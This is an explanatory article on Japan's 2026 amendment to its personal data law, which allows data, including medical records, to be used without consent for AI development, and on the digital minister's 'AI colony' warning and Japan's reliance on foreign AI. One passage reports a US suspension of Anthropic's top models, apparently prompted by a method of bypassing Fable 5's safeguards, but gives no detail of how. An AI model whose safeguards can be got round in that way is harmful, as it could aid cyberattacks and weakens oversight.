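# Japan's digital minister's "AI colony" warning and the law on using personal data for AI

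## The minister's warning and the bill it defended

On 5 June 2026 Hisashi Matsumoto, then Japan's digital minister, warned at a press briefing that the country could become an "AI colony". He was defending a government bill to amend the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), Japan's general data protection law. The most disputed part of the bill was a new exemption that allows organisations to collect personal data or share it with one another without the consent of the people concerned, so long as they use it only for statistics or for AI development that counts as statistics. The exemption covers medical histories and criminal records. Parliament passed the bill on 10 July, and its main part must take effect by 16 July 2028.

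### The remarks of 5 June

Matsumoto said he hoped many Japanese people would see the need to "press ahead with AI development, or we'll end up becoming an 'AI colony'" (Reuters, *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind*, 2026). AsiaOne, which ran the same Reuters story under the same title (2026), quotes his reason for the bill as "with AI development moving so fast, Japan can't afford to fall behind".

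The story quotes him only in English and omits the question that prompted his remarks. He did not define the phrase in the quoted remarks, so its meaning has to be inferred from one sentence and the circumstances. The lower house had passed the bill ten days earlier, and the upper house was still debating it. Some opposition parties objected that the bill raised the risk of data breaches. He appealed to the public, although the remaining votes were in the upper house.

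In April the minister had presented the bill as an opportunity for Japan. The minutes of the Council for Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform (デジタル行財政改革会議, 2026), which he chaired jointly with the chief cabinet secretary, record that on 20 April he promised to do everything he could to get the bill passed early, so that Japan would become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, while protecting personal information properly. In June he defended the same policy as a way to escape a danger.

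Others at the April meeting already wanted different things from the bill. Toshiaki Higashihara of Hitachi, who chairs the digital economy committee of the business federation Keidanren, thanked the government for the bill and asked it to stay in close contact with business over the detailed rules. Tsugumasa Muraoka, the governor of Yamaguchi prefecture, recognized the demand for data but also saw a risk to individuals' rights, and asked the government to design the system cautiously, with many possible uses in mind.

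Matsumoto, a former emergency doctor, was Minister for Digital Transformation, the English title used in the Digital Agency's *Minister Matsumoto delivered a Video Message*. Besides digital policy, he was responsible for the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), which enforces the APPI and writes its detailed rules. The commissioners decide cases independently, so the minister answers for the PPC in parliament but does not direct its rulings. He was therefore both promoting AI and speaking for the privacy regulator. According to FACTA's *「個情法」改悪* (2026), a magazine article hostile to the bill, the opposition member Akira Nagatsuma told him in a lower house committee on 27 May that he was doing whatever businesses asked, and questioned whether that suited the minister in charge of the PPC.

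Matsumoto has since left the post. The Digital Agency's *Press room* lists press conferences by a Minister Furukawa in November 2026.

### Personal data, consent and training

The APPI (*個人情報の保護に関する法律*) dates from 30 May 2003, and parliament has amended it many times since. It protects information that identifies living people. A name qualifies, as does a date of birth or other detail that someone could easily match with other records to identify the person. Some codes, such as a passport number or the digital template of a fingerprint, count on their own. The APPI uses "personal data" only for personal information in a searchable database, such as a hospital's patient records, though in ordinary use "personal data" and "personal information" mean the same thing.

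Sensitive personal information gets extra protection because it could expose a person to discrimination or prejudice. It includes race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime.

Under the older rule, according to Sim's *Japan Relaxes Data Protection Rules to Accelerate AI Innovation*, organisations could collect facts such as race, social status or medical information only if the individual agreed. Giving personal data to another organisation, known as third-party provision, also normally requires consent, whether or not the data are sensitive. The APPI already made exceptions to both requirements, including for protecting someone's life and for academic research.

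Suppose a company wants to build a system that spots early signs of kidney disease, and a hospital has twenty years of patient records. Under the older rules, the hospital would ordinarily have to ask each patient before sharing them, including patients who have moved or changed their names. An exception might cover a university hospital doing its own research, but generally not a company developing a product. The 2026 amendment adds another exception at both points, on different terms for each.

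The company would use the records to train an AI model. Current AI models are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. At the start these numbers are more or less random and the program's output is useless. The developer gives the program an example, say the test results from one patient's record, and has it predict something else in the record, such as whether the patient later fell ill. A training procedure measures the error in the prediction and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this with many examples until the parameters capture regularities that hold across patients, and the model can make useful predictions about people whose records it never processed. Language models learn in much the same way, except that they usually predict the next piece of a text.

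After training, the model runs on its parameters alone, so the developer could in principle delete the training records. This is roughly why the government can treat some AI development as a form of statistics. A table of average blood pressure by age is built from individual measurements but doesn't describe any particular person, and the same is supposed to be true of a trained model. However, models sometimes retain details of particular examples.

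The exemption also does not cover using a trained model to make a judgement about a particular person, as an insurer does when it feeds an applicant's history into one to decide on a premium.

The PPC had addressed AI training before the bill existed. In June 2023 it issued a caution to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, about collecting information for machine learning. According to *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (Watanabe, 2026), a law firm's guide to the new law, the PPC asked OpenAI to take steps such as removing sensitive personal information or making the individuals unidentifiable before turning the collected material into a training dataset.

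### How the bill became law

The bill came out of a regular review of the APPI, rather than from Matsumoto or his warning. A 2020 amendment to the law provides for a review every three years, and the PPC's *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026) dates the start of the current one to November 2023. The PPC published its views on the main issues in March 2025. That June, the cabinet adopted a basic policy on the use of data, and the government called for an early conclusion on the APPI amendment the PPC had proposed. The PPC set out its plan for the bill on 9 January 2026.

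The bill also covers much more than AI. It contains new rules on facial recognition data, protection for children under 16, direct duties for contractors that process data for others, heavier criminal penalties, and a surcharge that takes away the profit from certain serious breaches. Watanabe describes the design as opening the entrance while strengthening the exit, meaning that it allows more uses of data without consent but sets harsher consequences for use outside the permitted purpose. A party could therefore dislike the exemption but want much of the rest.

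Japan's parliament, the Diet, has a lower house (the House of Representatives) and an upper house (the House of Councillors). The cabinet drafts a bill like this one and submits it to the Diet. In the first house to consider it, a committee questions ministers, may hear outside experts, and votes. The full house, or plenary, votes next, and the other house then repeats both stages. Ordinarily both houses must agree, though the lower house can override a rejection with a two-thirds majority. The last step is promulgation, the formal publication of the law in the official gazette, and the deadlines for taking effect run from that date.

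Watanabe gives the dates for each stage. Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law* gives the parties' positions in the lower house. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) gives their positions in the upper house, as do two reports in Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's daily newspaper: *個人情報保護法改定案が可決* (2026) on the committee and *個人情報侵害に道* (2026) on the plenary session.

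| Date in 2026 | Stage | Reported in favour | Reported against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Cabinet approves the bill and submits it to the Diet | | |
| 21 May | Lower house committee passes it | a majority | |
| 26 May | Lower house plenary passes it | Liberal Democratic Party, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
| 8 July | Upper house committee passes it | Liberal Democratic Party, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito, Communist Party, Okinawa no Kaze |
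| 10 July | Upper house plenary passes it; the bill becomes law | Liberal Democratic Party, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito, Communist Party |
| 17 July | Promulgation as Law No. 56 of 2026 | | |

The Liberal Democratic Party and the Japan Innovation Party form the governing coalition. All the other parties in the table are in opposition, so the bill had some opposition support in both houses. The AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded Team Mirai, a small party. The parties that voted against the bill differ between the houses partly because lower house members of the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito formed the Centrist Reform Alliance early in 2026, while their upper house colleagues stayed in the old parties.

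Sensitive personal information was the main point of dispute throughout. On 12 May, a questioner in the lower house committee asked the government whether an organisation could obtain or pass on someone's unpublished medical history, with the name still attached, without that person's consent. The government said it could if the purpose fell under the exemption. The committee heard outside experts two days later and passed the bill the following week.

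Three opposition groups, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and the small Okinawan group Okinawa no Kaze, proposed an amendment in the upper house committee on 8 July to remove sensitive personal information from the exemption. The committee rejected it and passed the government's text unchanged. The amendment would have kept the exemption for other personal data, which suggests that the three groups objected more to including data such as medical and criminal records than to training AI without consent.

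Mikishi Daimon of the Communist Party raised a more fundamental objection, arguing in the committee that the bill would in effect dismantle consent as the basic principle of data protection. In his view, people's right to control information about themselves follows from the constitutional right to privacy, so the government should not waive consent on their behalf. He also thought the bill did nothing about AI profiling that could lead to discrimination, and that pressure from business had shrunk the surcharge.

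Both committees attached supplementary resolutions, which are non-binding, listing requests to the government about how to apply the law. Seven parliamentary groups sponsored the upper house resolution, though only four parties had backed the bill there. Some of the bill's opponents evidently wanted to influence how the law would be applied, since they could not stop it.

On the day of the final vote, the upper house also passed a companion bill on government-held data. It lets certified private operators use data such as official map information, for instance to develop self-driving vehicles. Matsumoto had presented the two bills together in April as one effort to help data move between the public and private sectors.

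### The argument the warning implies

In the two quoted sentences, Matsumoto says that Japan must press ahead with AI and that the change in the law is meant to stop the country falling behind. Concluding from this that parliament should drop the consent requirement takes several more steps, most of which he left unstated. The reconstruction below supplies them, though Matsumoto did not set out his case this way and might have worded parts of it differently.

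1. Japan depends on foreign AI and is falling behind.
2. Such dependence is a serious harm.
3. Consent rules are a real obstacle to catching up.
4. Easing those rules costs individuals little enough.
5. The gain goes to Japan.

The first premise combines two separate claims, that Japan relies heavily on imported AI and that it is falling behind. A country might rely heavily on imported AI while closing the gap, or have a respectable industry of its own while losing ground. The warning seems to depend on both claims, since the minister spoke of what Japan would "end up becoming" and of a race it must not lose.

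The word "colony" implies the second premise, that dependence on AI is worse than ordinary trade, because countries import plenty of technology without being called colonies of the exporters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan risks becoming an 'AI colony', its digital minister warns*, offers one reading, that a country unable to build its own AI has to live with systems and rules that others set.

The third premise is the first to connect the argument to this particular bill. It requires that developers in Japan lack useful data partly because of consent rules, and that having this data would noticeably improve what they build. The premise could still hold if a shortage of chips, money or skilled engineers were a bigger obstacle, as long as loosening the rules made a real difference.

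How much risk to individuals counts as "little enough" in the fourth premise depends on how much harm the law would prevent. Someone who takes the second premise very seriously can accept more exposure of medical records than someone who considers foreign AI a mild inconvenience. It also depends on safeguards, including what the law forbids and how well the PPC can catch people who break it.

The fifth premise is that enough of the exemption's benefit will stay in Japan to reduce its dependence on foreign AI, even if foreign companies also gain. Matsumoto said in April that the aim was to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop AI, and foreign companies can develop AI there too. If they used the exemption as readily as Japanese companies, or to better effect, the law might leave the dependence unchanged or even deepen it. This possibility is central to the objection from digital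 sovereignty.

The first two premises would support almost any policy in favour of Japanese AI. The government was already using subsidies and targeted procurement, according to AsiaOne, and neither involves anyone's medical history. So a person could accept everything Matsumoto said about an "AI colony" and still vote against the bill by rejecting any one of the other three premises. Someone who thinks the warning is exaggerated might still back the exemption because they think better medical models are worth having whoever builds them, though they would still need to accept the fourth premise.

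## What "AI colony" means

Matsumoto's phrase could refer to at least four problems. Foreign suppliers might cut off Japan's access to AI or raise their prices. The profits from AI might flow abroad. Foreign companies and governments might set the rules and values built into the systems that Japanese people use. Others might take the population's data for their own benefit. A country can have one of these problems without the rest, and the APPI's consent rules matter much more to some of them than to others.

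### Four possible meanings

A country that buys its AI from abroad is vulnerable to its suppliers only if it also lacks both a substitute and leverage. A substitute is something it could switch to quickly and at a bearable cost, such as a domestic model, a rival foreign supplier or a model already downloaded to its own machines. Leverage is something that the supplier or its government wants in return. Japan could import all its AI and still be fairly safe if several foreign companies competed for its business. If all those companies were American, though, competition would protect Japan against price rises but not against an order from the US government.

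Paying foreign companies does not necessarily make a country poorer either. A hospital that pays an American company for a diagnostic model may save more than it spends. The complaint about profits holds only if the country loses most of the value that AI creates there and lacks comparable income from its own exports or from shares it owns in the foreign companies. The country could lose that value if a seller faced so little competition that it could charge nearly as much as the product was worth to the buyer. Economists call the excess over a competitive price "rent".

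Rules and values matter here because whoever trains a model influences what it refuses to discuss, how it describes a disputed border and which languages it handles well. A country would be an AI colony only if it lost the practical power to change such things, either through its own laws or by choosing a different model. Japan still had some of that power in 2023, when the PPC cautioned OpenAI about collecting data for training. But a regulator might be less willing to press a company if hospitals and ministries could not do without its product.

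The complaint about data applies when people lose control over information about themselves and someone else gets most of the benefit, even if that someone is Japanese. For example, it would apply to a company in Osaka that trained a product on patients' records if the patients had no say and gained little.

Matsumoto's quoted remarks best fit a warning about reliance on suppliers, because he spoke of falling behind and proposed developing more AI. They are also compatible with worries about profits or rules. He is least likely to have been warning about data being taken, since he was defending a bill that lets organisations use data without asking.

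### The academic versions

Scholars were describing digital technology as colonial years before Matsumoto did. The sociologist Nick Couldry and the media scholar Ulises Mejias made this argument about data in *Data colonialism* (2018). In a later interview with D'Alton for the LSE Review of Books, they described data colonialism as a developing social order that rests on "a new attempt to seize the world's resources for the benefit of elites". They argue that it takes data about people's lives, much as the old colonialism took land, resources and labour.

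Consent is central to Couldry and Mejias's charge. Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, recounts one of their favourite comparisons in *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter. Spanish conquerors in the Americas read out a document called the Requerimiento, which told indigenous people to accept Spanish rule or face dispossession and enslavement. The listeners did not understand it. Couldry and Mejias see something similar when a person clicks "accept" on terms that hardly anyone reads, because the company gets formal approval without the person really agreeing to anything.

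So critics can use the minister's word against his own bill, as the opposition did in parliament with the phrase "digital colony". If a meaningless click is a colonial way of taking data, a law that drops even the click looks worse. This argument applies even if no foreigners get the data. A defender of the bill could reply that consent does not protect people who don't read what they are agreeing to, so a legal limit on how organisations may use the data could protect them better. A defender could also point out that the definition requires elites to benefit, whereas a model that spots kidney disease early might help the patients whose records trained it. Whether either answer works depends on how strict the limits are and who benefits.

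Michael Kwet, a scholar of technology in South Africa, developed a second version, called digital colonialism, which is about countries more than individuals. His Transnational Institute essay, *Digital colonialism*, defines it as using digital technology for the "political, economic and social domination of another nation or territory". An earlier academic article, also titled *Digital colonialism* (Kwet 2019), traces this power to American companies' control of software, hardware and network connections, which lets them extract rent and carry out surveillance. The essay adds a feedback loop in which the companies with the most data build the best AI services, which attract more users, who supply more data.

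Kwet's definition therefore covers all four meanings above, but it is hard to meet because it requires domination, which is more than a poor bargaining position. He also applies it to the Global South, a category Japan doesn't easily fit. Kwet notes that Japan often had a larger share of the profits in technology industries than China did, citing figures from the economist Sean Starrs that predate the current AI boom.

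The remedy is usually called digital sovereignty. In his Ideas Letter essay, Slobodian describes its aim as giving states the practical capacity to use the independence that international law already grants them. His example is Brazil, which took legal action when Elon Musk's social network X did not comply with its rules, and has promoted data centres on its own territory. A country need not make everything itself. Reynolds (2026) reports in *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says* that AI leaders at a Montreal conference in September 2026 recommended building at home and working with trusted allies. Cooke, in *In the Data Age, Digital Sovereignty is a Decolonization Project*, goes further and presents digital sovereignty as the way for countries of the Global South to escape a new colonisation.

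But sovereignty in this sense belongs to the state. A government could increase it by opening its citizens' records to domestic companies, which would give the citizens less say over their data. Slobodian finds a related worry among theorists of data colonialism, who fear that a new elite could take over nationalised data and leave the imbalance of power unchanged. A minister can therefore see the bill as an escape from colonial status while a critic sees the bill itself as colonial.

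### Hard cases

Most people use the leading AI models over the internet, with the model running in the supplier's data centre, where the supplier can change it or switch it off. Kwet considers this a serious loss of control. Free-software licences gave users the right to study and modify programs, but that right is of little use when the program runs on a company's computers. A country that pays for foreign models but runs them on its own machines regains much of the control, because its data can stay at home and nobody abroad can simply switch the model off. The supplier can still refuse to renew the licence or provide the next version, and the fees still leave the country. Such a country seems more like a customer than a colony, though its position weakens as its copy of the model goes out of date.

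Japan also has domestic models built on foreign open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The clearest case is RakutenAI-7B, an early model from the online retailer Rakuten. According to its page in NVIDIA's model catalogue, Rakuten started from the trained parameters of Mistral-7B, a French model. Rakuten also enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 entries so that the model could split Japanese text into fewer pieces.

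Its much larger successor, Rakuten AI 3.0, is harder to classify. In its March announcement, Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open source community" and its own bilingual data, but didn't name a base model. Rakuten's model card gives its size as 671 billion parameters. The Hugging Face page for a compressed version, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, lists the architecture as that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. The technology blog KOCPC reported that Rakuten's configuration file named DeepSeek-V3 and that the number of layers and other dimensions matched that model's exactly. It called Rakuten's model a repackaging and accused the company of deleting DeepSeek's licence notice before adding one back.

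The match makes it likely that Rakuten began with DeepSeek's trained parameters, because training a model of this size from scratch would be very expensive. It isn't proof, because an architecture is only a design and Rakuten could have trained its own parameters for it. Either way, DeepSeek can't take back files that others have already downloaded, and Rakuten has published its own model for anyone to run. But Rakuten would not control the next base model. If Chinese and French developers stopped publishing their parameters, Rakuten would have to train a base model from scratch or keep using outdated ones. Its models would also keep any political slant in the base model that Rakuten failed to train away.

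A leading Japanese AI company might train all its own models and still buy its chips abroad. AsiaOne reports that Japan's government is backing SoftBank, Sakura Internet and domestic chipmakers to expand computing capacity at home. But a data centre in Japan can still be full of imported processors. Chips keep working after the seller stops selling, so a cut-off would hurt gradually, as demand grew and machines wore out. Slobodian writes in The Ideas Letter that China has built its own version of everything from hardware to apps except the most advanced AI chips. Hardly anyone would call China a colony for that reason, so dependence on imported chips can't be enough on its own to make a country an AI colony.

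In the same weeks as the warning, Japan was promised access to an AI model from its ally, the United States. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, is very good at finding security flaws in software, and at first Anthropic let only some American organisations use it. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, said that the US Treasury secretary had told her on 12 May that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access within two weeks (Adnkronos, *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*, 2026). On 2 June, she announced that the government and some Japanese financial institutions were joining Anthropic's access programme, as the two countries had agreed (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026).

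On 12 June, a week after Matsumoto's warning, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government cited national security and was apparently responding to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not practically separate customers by nationality on a shared service (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). By several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

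Washington let some "trusted" American companies regain access about two weeks later (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Users worldwide did not regain access until 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown (McCann, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026).

The order made no exception for allies, despite Japan's agreement with the US Treasury. Its effect on Japan is less clear. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Japanese banks may have kept any earlier version of Mythos they already had. In a Financial Services Agency (2026) transcript dated 16 June, Katayama did not sound alarmed when she spoke to reporters again. She said Japan had received no precise official explanation, but that a suspension of its testing was "not necessarily a major issue". She raised the concern that releasing the new models, even for three days,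 might have increased the risks. Anthropic maintained that rival models, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, which is also American, could do what had worried the government. So a sudden cut-off is possible even for an ally, but this one was short and left substitutes available.

### Whether "colony" exaggerates

One objection to the term is that colonial powers ruled by force. Kwet's own list of what Europeans did includes seizing and settling land, sending gunboats and exploiting labour to extract raw materials. Nobody is doing this to Japan. It has its own parliament and courts, and its companies can turn down a contract with an AI supplier. Korea and Taiwan had no such choice under Japanese rule, which lasted until 1945.

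Slobodian, in The Ideas Letter, objects for different reasons. He thinks talk of empire expresses shock more than it explains anything. He also finds the comparison strained, because people under direct colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, while users often don't know a company is harvesting their data until someone tells them. Users also get real pleasure and convenience in return. He accepts that the word can mobilise people, which is presumably why Matsumoto used it.

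But some of his history supports the other side. Empires usually governed through local middlemen, he writes, and they traded with the people they ruled, though on unequal terms. Scholars have also long argued over whether the United States could be an empire without governing territory, through the dollar and international financial institutions. If force was only part of what made a place a colony, the absence of military force doesn't settle whether the term "AI colony" fits.

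The best reply to the objection is that a right to choose is worth little without alternatives. A hospital may be free to cancel its contract with an American supplier, but if its records, scheduling and diagnosis all run on that supplier's model, leaving could take years. If Kwet's feedback loop also operates, the leaders get further ahead and the alternatives get worse, even if nobody makes any threats.

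"Colony" differs from "dependence" mainly in suggesting that the weaker side can't leave. That overstates Japan's position so far, because it can use open-weight models and choose between competing suppliers. But Matsumoto was talking about what might happen to Japan in the future, and developers could stop releasing open-weight models.

Other governments have mostly described the worry differently. The day before Matsumoto's briefing, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, launched an AI strategy and said that AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance*). ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026) reports that he meant foreign platforms. In the same week, the European Union announced a package to reduce its reliance on American technology companies.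 Reynolds reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that a country that failed to build its own AI would have to "rent" from its neighbours. In October the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, warned that Britain could become a high-value AI customer (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

"Rent" and "customer" describe a commercial relationship that a country might regret but could survive. "Weaponised" implies hostile intent, which Matsumoto did not mention in his quoted remarks. The nearest match to his wording came from Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam AI, who gives the warning in the title of Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Raghavan stands to gain if people believe him, because his company builds Indian models.

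## How far Japan depends on foreign AI

When the Japanese government proposed a general law on AI in 2025, it argued that Japan was behind in both developing and using the technology. The Cabinet Office's one-page outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, gave figures for 2023. Private investment in AI was about $0.7 billion in Japan, the twelfth-highest in the world, and $67.2 billion in the United States. In Japan, 9% of people used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

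Both figures were out of date by the time Matsumoto gave his warning. The investment gap had become much wider, while the gap in use had narrowed.

### Investment and use since 2023

The government took its investment figures from a yearly report by Stanford University. The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts private AI investment in 2025 at $1.11 billion in Japan and $285.9 billion in the United States. Over two years, Japan's total grew by more than half while the American total more than quadrupled, so the United States went from attracting about 96 times as much as Japan to about 258 times. Japan came fourteenth of the fifteen countries listed, behind Singapore and Belgium. Stanciuc reports that the government thinks Japan trails some smaller economies and that the gap is widening every year.

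The figures on use come from surveys by the communications ministry, most recently for its annual white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (総務省, 2026).

| | Japan, 2023 | Japan, 2025 | US, 2023 | US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | $0.7 billion | $1.11 billion | $67.2 billion | $285.9 billion |
| Individuals who have used generative AI | 9.1% | 58.8% | 46.3% | 75.6% |
| Companies using generative AI at work | 47% | 86.4% | 85% | 90.9% |

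The investment row counts money that AI companies raise from venture capital funds and similar investors. It excludes subsidies and what established companies such as Hitachi spend on their own AI, so it probably misses much of the AI spending in Japan. A few very large deals also inflate the American total, including a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI led by SoftBank, a Japanese company. SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate, a venture that plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on data centres in the United States by 2029. Part of the gap is therefore Japanese money going to America, which may earn Japan a share of the profits but does little for AI development in Japan. Even without the OpenAI round, the United States would have attracted more than 220 times as much investment as Japan.

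Japan does better on the number of new companies. Stanford HAI counts 56 newly funded Japanese AI companies in 2025, almost as many as in South Korea (59) and more than in Singapore (49). Japanese founders can evidently start companies, but they raise little money for them.

The weakness also predates generative AI. According to the communications ministry's overview of the white paper, price-adjusted private spending on information technology roughly tripled in Japan between 1995 and 2024 but grew about twentyfold in the United States. The number of researchers in Japan's information and communications industry fell from 184,000 in fiscal 2013 to 150,000 in fiscal 2024.

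Use has risen, but by slightly less than the table suggests, because the ministry's latest survey was the first to include 15- to 19-year-olds, 92% of whom had used generative AI. Among Japanese respondents aged 20 and over, the figure was 52.2%. The American figure for the same ages works out at about 74%, which leaves a gap of 22 percentage points, down from 42 a year earlier. The ministry recruited respondents from an online panel and surveyed nobody over 69, so the share of the whole population that has used generative AI is probably lower. The ministry also found that about 30% of Japanese users use AI almost every day, compared with more than 40% of users in the United States, Germany and China.

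The company figures need more caution because the ministry surveyed only managers at businesses that had already begun to digitise. Many of these companies use AI for little more than drafting emails and minutes. Among those making some organised effort to change their work through AI, only 24.5% in Japan had trained a model on their own data or built a database for a model to search, compared with 57.2% in the United States and 73.0% in China.

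The growth in AI use doesn't make Japan less dependent on foreign suppliers. If most of the new users chose ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, it made the country more dependent. A country can also lead in developing AI without leading in its use. Stanford HAI, which measures adoption differently from the ministry, ranks the United States only 24th in the world, at 28.3%, although the country leads in both investment and models. The growth in use answers the complaint that Japanese people were ignoring AI, but it is weak evidence against the "AI colony" warning, because people in such a colony could also use AI heavily.

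### Dependence from chips to applications

An AI service needs chips, data centres to house them, a trained model and an application that people can use. Japan's position differs at each layer.

Japan is weakest in chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Chips from the American company Nvidia provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and chips from Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. Japan has no domestic substitute, but hardly any country does. China has a partial one in Huawei's chips, and the American companies that design the best chips also depend on Taiwanese factories. But Japan has some leverage in chips that it lacks in other areas, because its companies supply many of the machines and chemicals that chip factories use.

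Data centres are easier to build at home, but owning one doesn't guarantee control of the services it runs. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and American companies run many of the cloud services that Japanese businesses rent. In its 2025 white paper, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says foreign platform companies have a strong presence in Japan and a growing influence over physical infrastructure such as submarine cables and power plants. Japan has some public computing capacity, including ABCI 3.0, a national AI computer used to train several of the country's research models, but ABCI 3.0's processors come from Nvidia.

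Stanford HAI counts "notable" AI models, which the research group Epoch AI selects for technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation. In 2025 the United States produced 50 of them, China 30, South Korea 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain one each. Japan is missing from the chart. That doesn't prove it produced none, since the chart covers only selected places and deciding which models are notable involves judgement. South Korea has a smaller economy than Japan, so economic size alone can't explain the difference between them.

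A latecomer has the best chance in AI applications, which Stanford HAI finds less concentrated than models or computing. A Japanese software company can write a good program for hospitals without training a model. But if the program sends every request to an American model, the hospital depends on that model even if it has never signed a contract with the model's developer.

### How Japanese models compare

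Japan has more models of its own than the list of notable ones suggests. Some developers trained theirs from scratch, while others continued training a foreign open-weight model. Developers who train from scratch control the whole process and can repeat it. Continued training costs much less and often gives a better model for the money, but it depends on someone else supplying the model to start from.

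| Model | Developer | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 | National Institute of Informatics | 8 billion and 32 billion | From scratch |
| Japanese-language model | National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) | 208 billion | From scratch |
| PLaMo 3 NICT | NICT and Preferred Networks | 2, 8 and 31 billion | From scratch |
| Stockmark-2-100B | Stockmark | 100 billion | From scratch |
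| Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP | ELYZA, part of the telecoms group KDDI | 70 billion | Llama 3.1 (Meta, US) |
| RakutenAI-7B | Rakuten | 7 billion | Mistral-7B (France) |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Rakuten | 671 billion | Probably DeepSeek-V3 (China) |

The best-documented results are for LLM-jp-4, which the National Institute of Informatics (NII) released in April 2026. According to NII's project summary, researchers trained it on about 11.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a substantial amount, though the leading developers use tens of trillions. The scores below are from the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test in which another AI model marks answers to open-ended questions out of ten.

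| Model | Japanese MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4, 32 billion parameters | 7.82 |
| LLM-jp-4, 8 billion parameters | 7.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open-weight) | 7.33 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 7.29 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba, China, open-weight) | 7.14 |

NII reports that the models also beat GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B on the English version. On llm-jp-eval, a broader set of tests, they scored only about as well on average as Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

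The comparison with Qwen3-8B is the most informative, because the smaller LLM-jp-4 has the same number of parameters. It suggests that a Japanese public institute can train a small model from scratch as well as a leading Chinese company could about a year earlier. Beating GPT-4o is less impressive, because OpenAI released that model in May 2024. By February 2026, two months before LLM-jp-4 came out, the Swallow LLM leaderboard of Japanese and English tests included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were much stronger. MT-Bench also rewards fluent answers to short questions, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a model can work on a piece of software for a whole day, as the best models of late 2026 often can.

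Two other public efforts aim to build larger models or better data. NICT, a state research institute, collected 22.9 terabytes of Japanese text from about 38 billion web pages. It believes this was the largest such collection in the world, and it has since built one nearly twice that size. It used part of the data for its 208-billion-parameter model, which it wanted to be faithful to Japanese culture. NICT also worked with the Tokyo company Preferred Networks on the PLaMo 3 NICT models. The company developed a commercial version from them, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, and released it in beta in March 2026.

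Preferred Networks saves computing power by reusing parameters between models of different sizes, according to a project summary from NEDO, the state agency that funded the work. It uses a trained small model's parameters as starting values for a larger model, which then helps train an improved small one. The aim is to match models several times bigger. This approach makes sense for a company that can't afford as many chips as its American rivals.

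Stockmark's 100-billion-parameter model uses the architecture of Meta's Llama, according to a catalogue of Japanese models kept by LLM-jp, the research group behind LLM-jp-4. Stockmark took only the design and trained the model itself, on 1.5 trillion tokens. Because Meta published the design, it could hardly stop anyone in Japan from using it again.

Swallow, by contrast, takes open-weight models from OpenAI and Alibaba and improves their Japanese. A developer that works this way gets most of the benefit of a foreign company's training budget for free. This helps explain why so few Japanese companies train large models from scratch, so their number is an imperfect measure of what the country could do if it had to.

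### The digital trade deficit

Japan pays much more for foreign digital services than it earns from selling its own. In *過去最高を記録した経常黒字の実体*, Suzuki (2026), an economist at Sumitomo Corporation Global Research, puts this deficit at ¥2.1 trillion in 2014 and ¥6.7 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 1% of Japan's GDP. The deficit covers many services, including cloud computing, online advertising, consulting and copyright royalties.

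Kugo (2026), of the Institute for International Monetary Affairs, breaks down the 2025 deficit in *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴*. Professional and management consulting accounted for ¥2.5 trillion. This category includes advertising space on websites and social networks, and Suzuki identifies this advertising as the main reason the category grew. Communications, computer and information services accounted for ¥2.4 trillion. Kugo takes this as a sign that Japan increasingly depends on foreign software and cloud services. Most of the rest was royalties.

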